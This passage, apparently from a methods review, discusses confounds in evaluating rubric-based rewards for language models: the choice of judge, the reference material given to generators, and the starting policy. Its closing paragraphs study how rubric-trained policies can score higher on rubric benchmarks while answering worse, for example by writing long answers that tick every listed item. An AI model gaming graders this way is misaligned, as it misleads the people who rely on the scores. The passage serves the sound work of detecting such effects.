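Papers use different judges, and a better judge can matter more than a better rubric. In *RubricBench*, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Pro, with no rubric for either, raised accuracy by 17 points. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a rubric of its own added only 3 more. When a paper introduces a new scheme and a new judge together, readers can therefore mistake the judge's contribution for the scheme's.

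Reference material has a similar effect. Tkachenko and colleagues tested one generator with the prompt alone and then with sample answers and any expert material. The correlation between its rubrics and the experts' rubrics rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on HealthBench and from 0.23 to 0.35 on PRBench, which covers law and finance. On a third benchmark, which had sample answers but no expert material, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.27. All three changes are larger than Rubricon's average lead over the recursive method. In the same study, OpenRubrics had a correlation of 0.07 on PRBench and Rubricon had 0.52, but OpenRubrics received only the prompt, while Rubricon also received experts' step-by-step reasoning.

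The gain from a reward also depends on the starting policy. The same PaTaRM reward raised the IFEval average by 9.1 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.9 for Qwen3-14B. Almost any reasonable reward will produce some of the many easy improvements available to a policy without instruction training. This also limits the comparison in *ARES*, which started from a base model and found its largest difference on instruction-following.

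The hardest problem to notice is a test that resembles the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks by 6.4 points. Six of the seven scores rose, but the score on MedQA, a medical exam scored without a rubric, fell by 2.6 points. At 8 billion parameters it fell by only 0.2, so the harm isn't consistent, but testing only on rubric-based benchmarks would have missed it.

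Changing the grader removes only part of this problem. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 rescore the final answers, and Rubricon's advantage remained, so the policy probably had not merely learned the quirks of the training judge. But all the graders used the same physicians' criteria, so they would all reward a long answer that mentions every item on the list. Detecting that fault requires a test with a different standard, such as exam questions with known answers or physicians who compare whole answers without a rubric.
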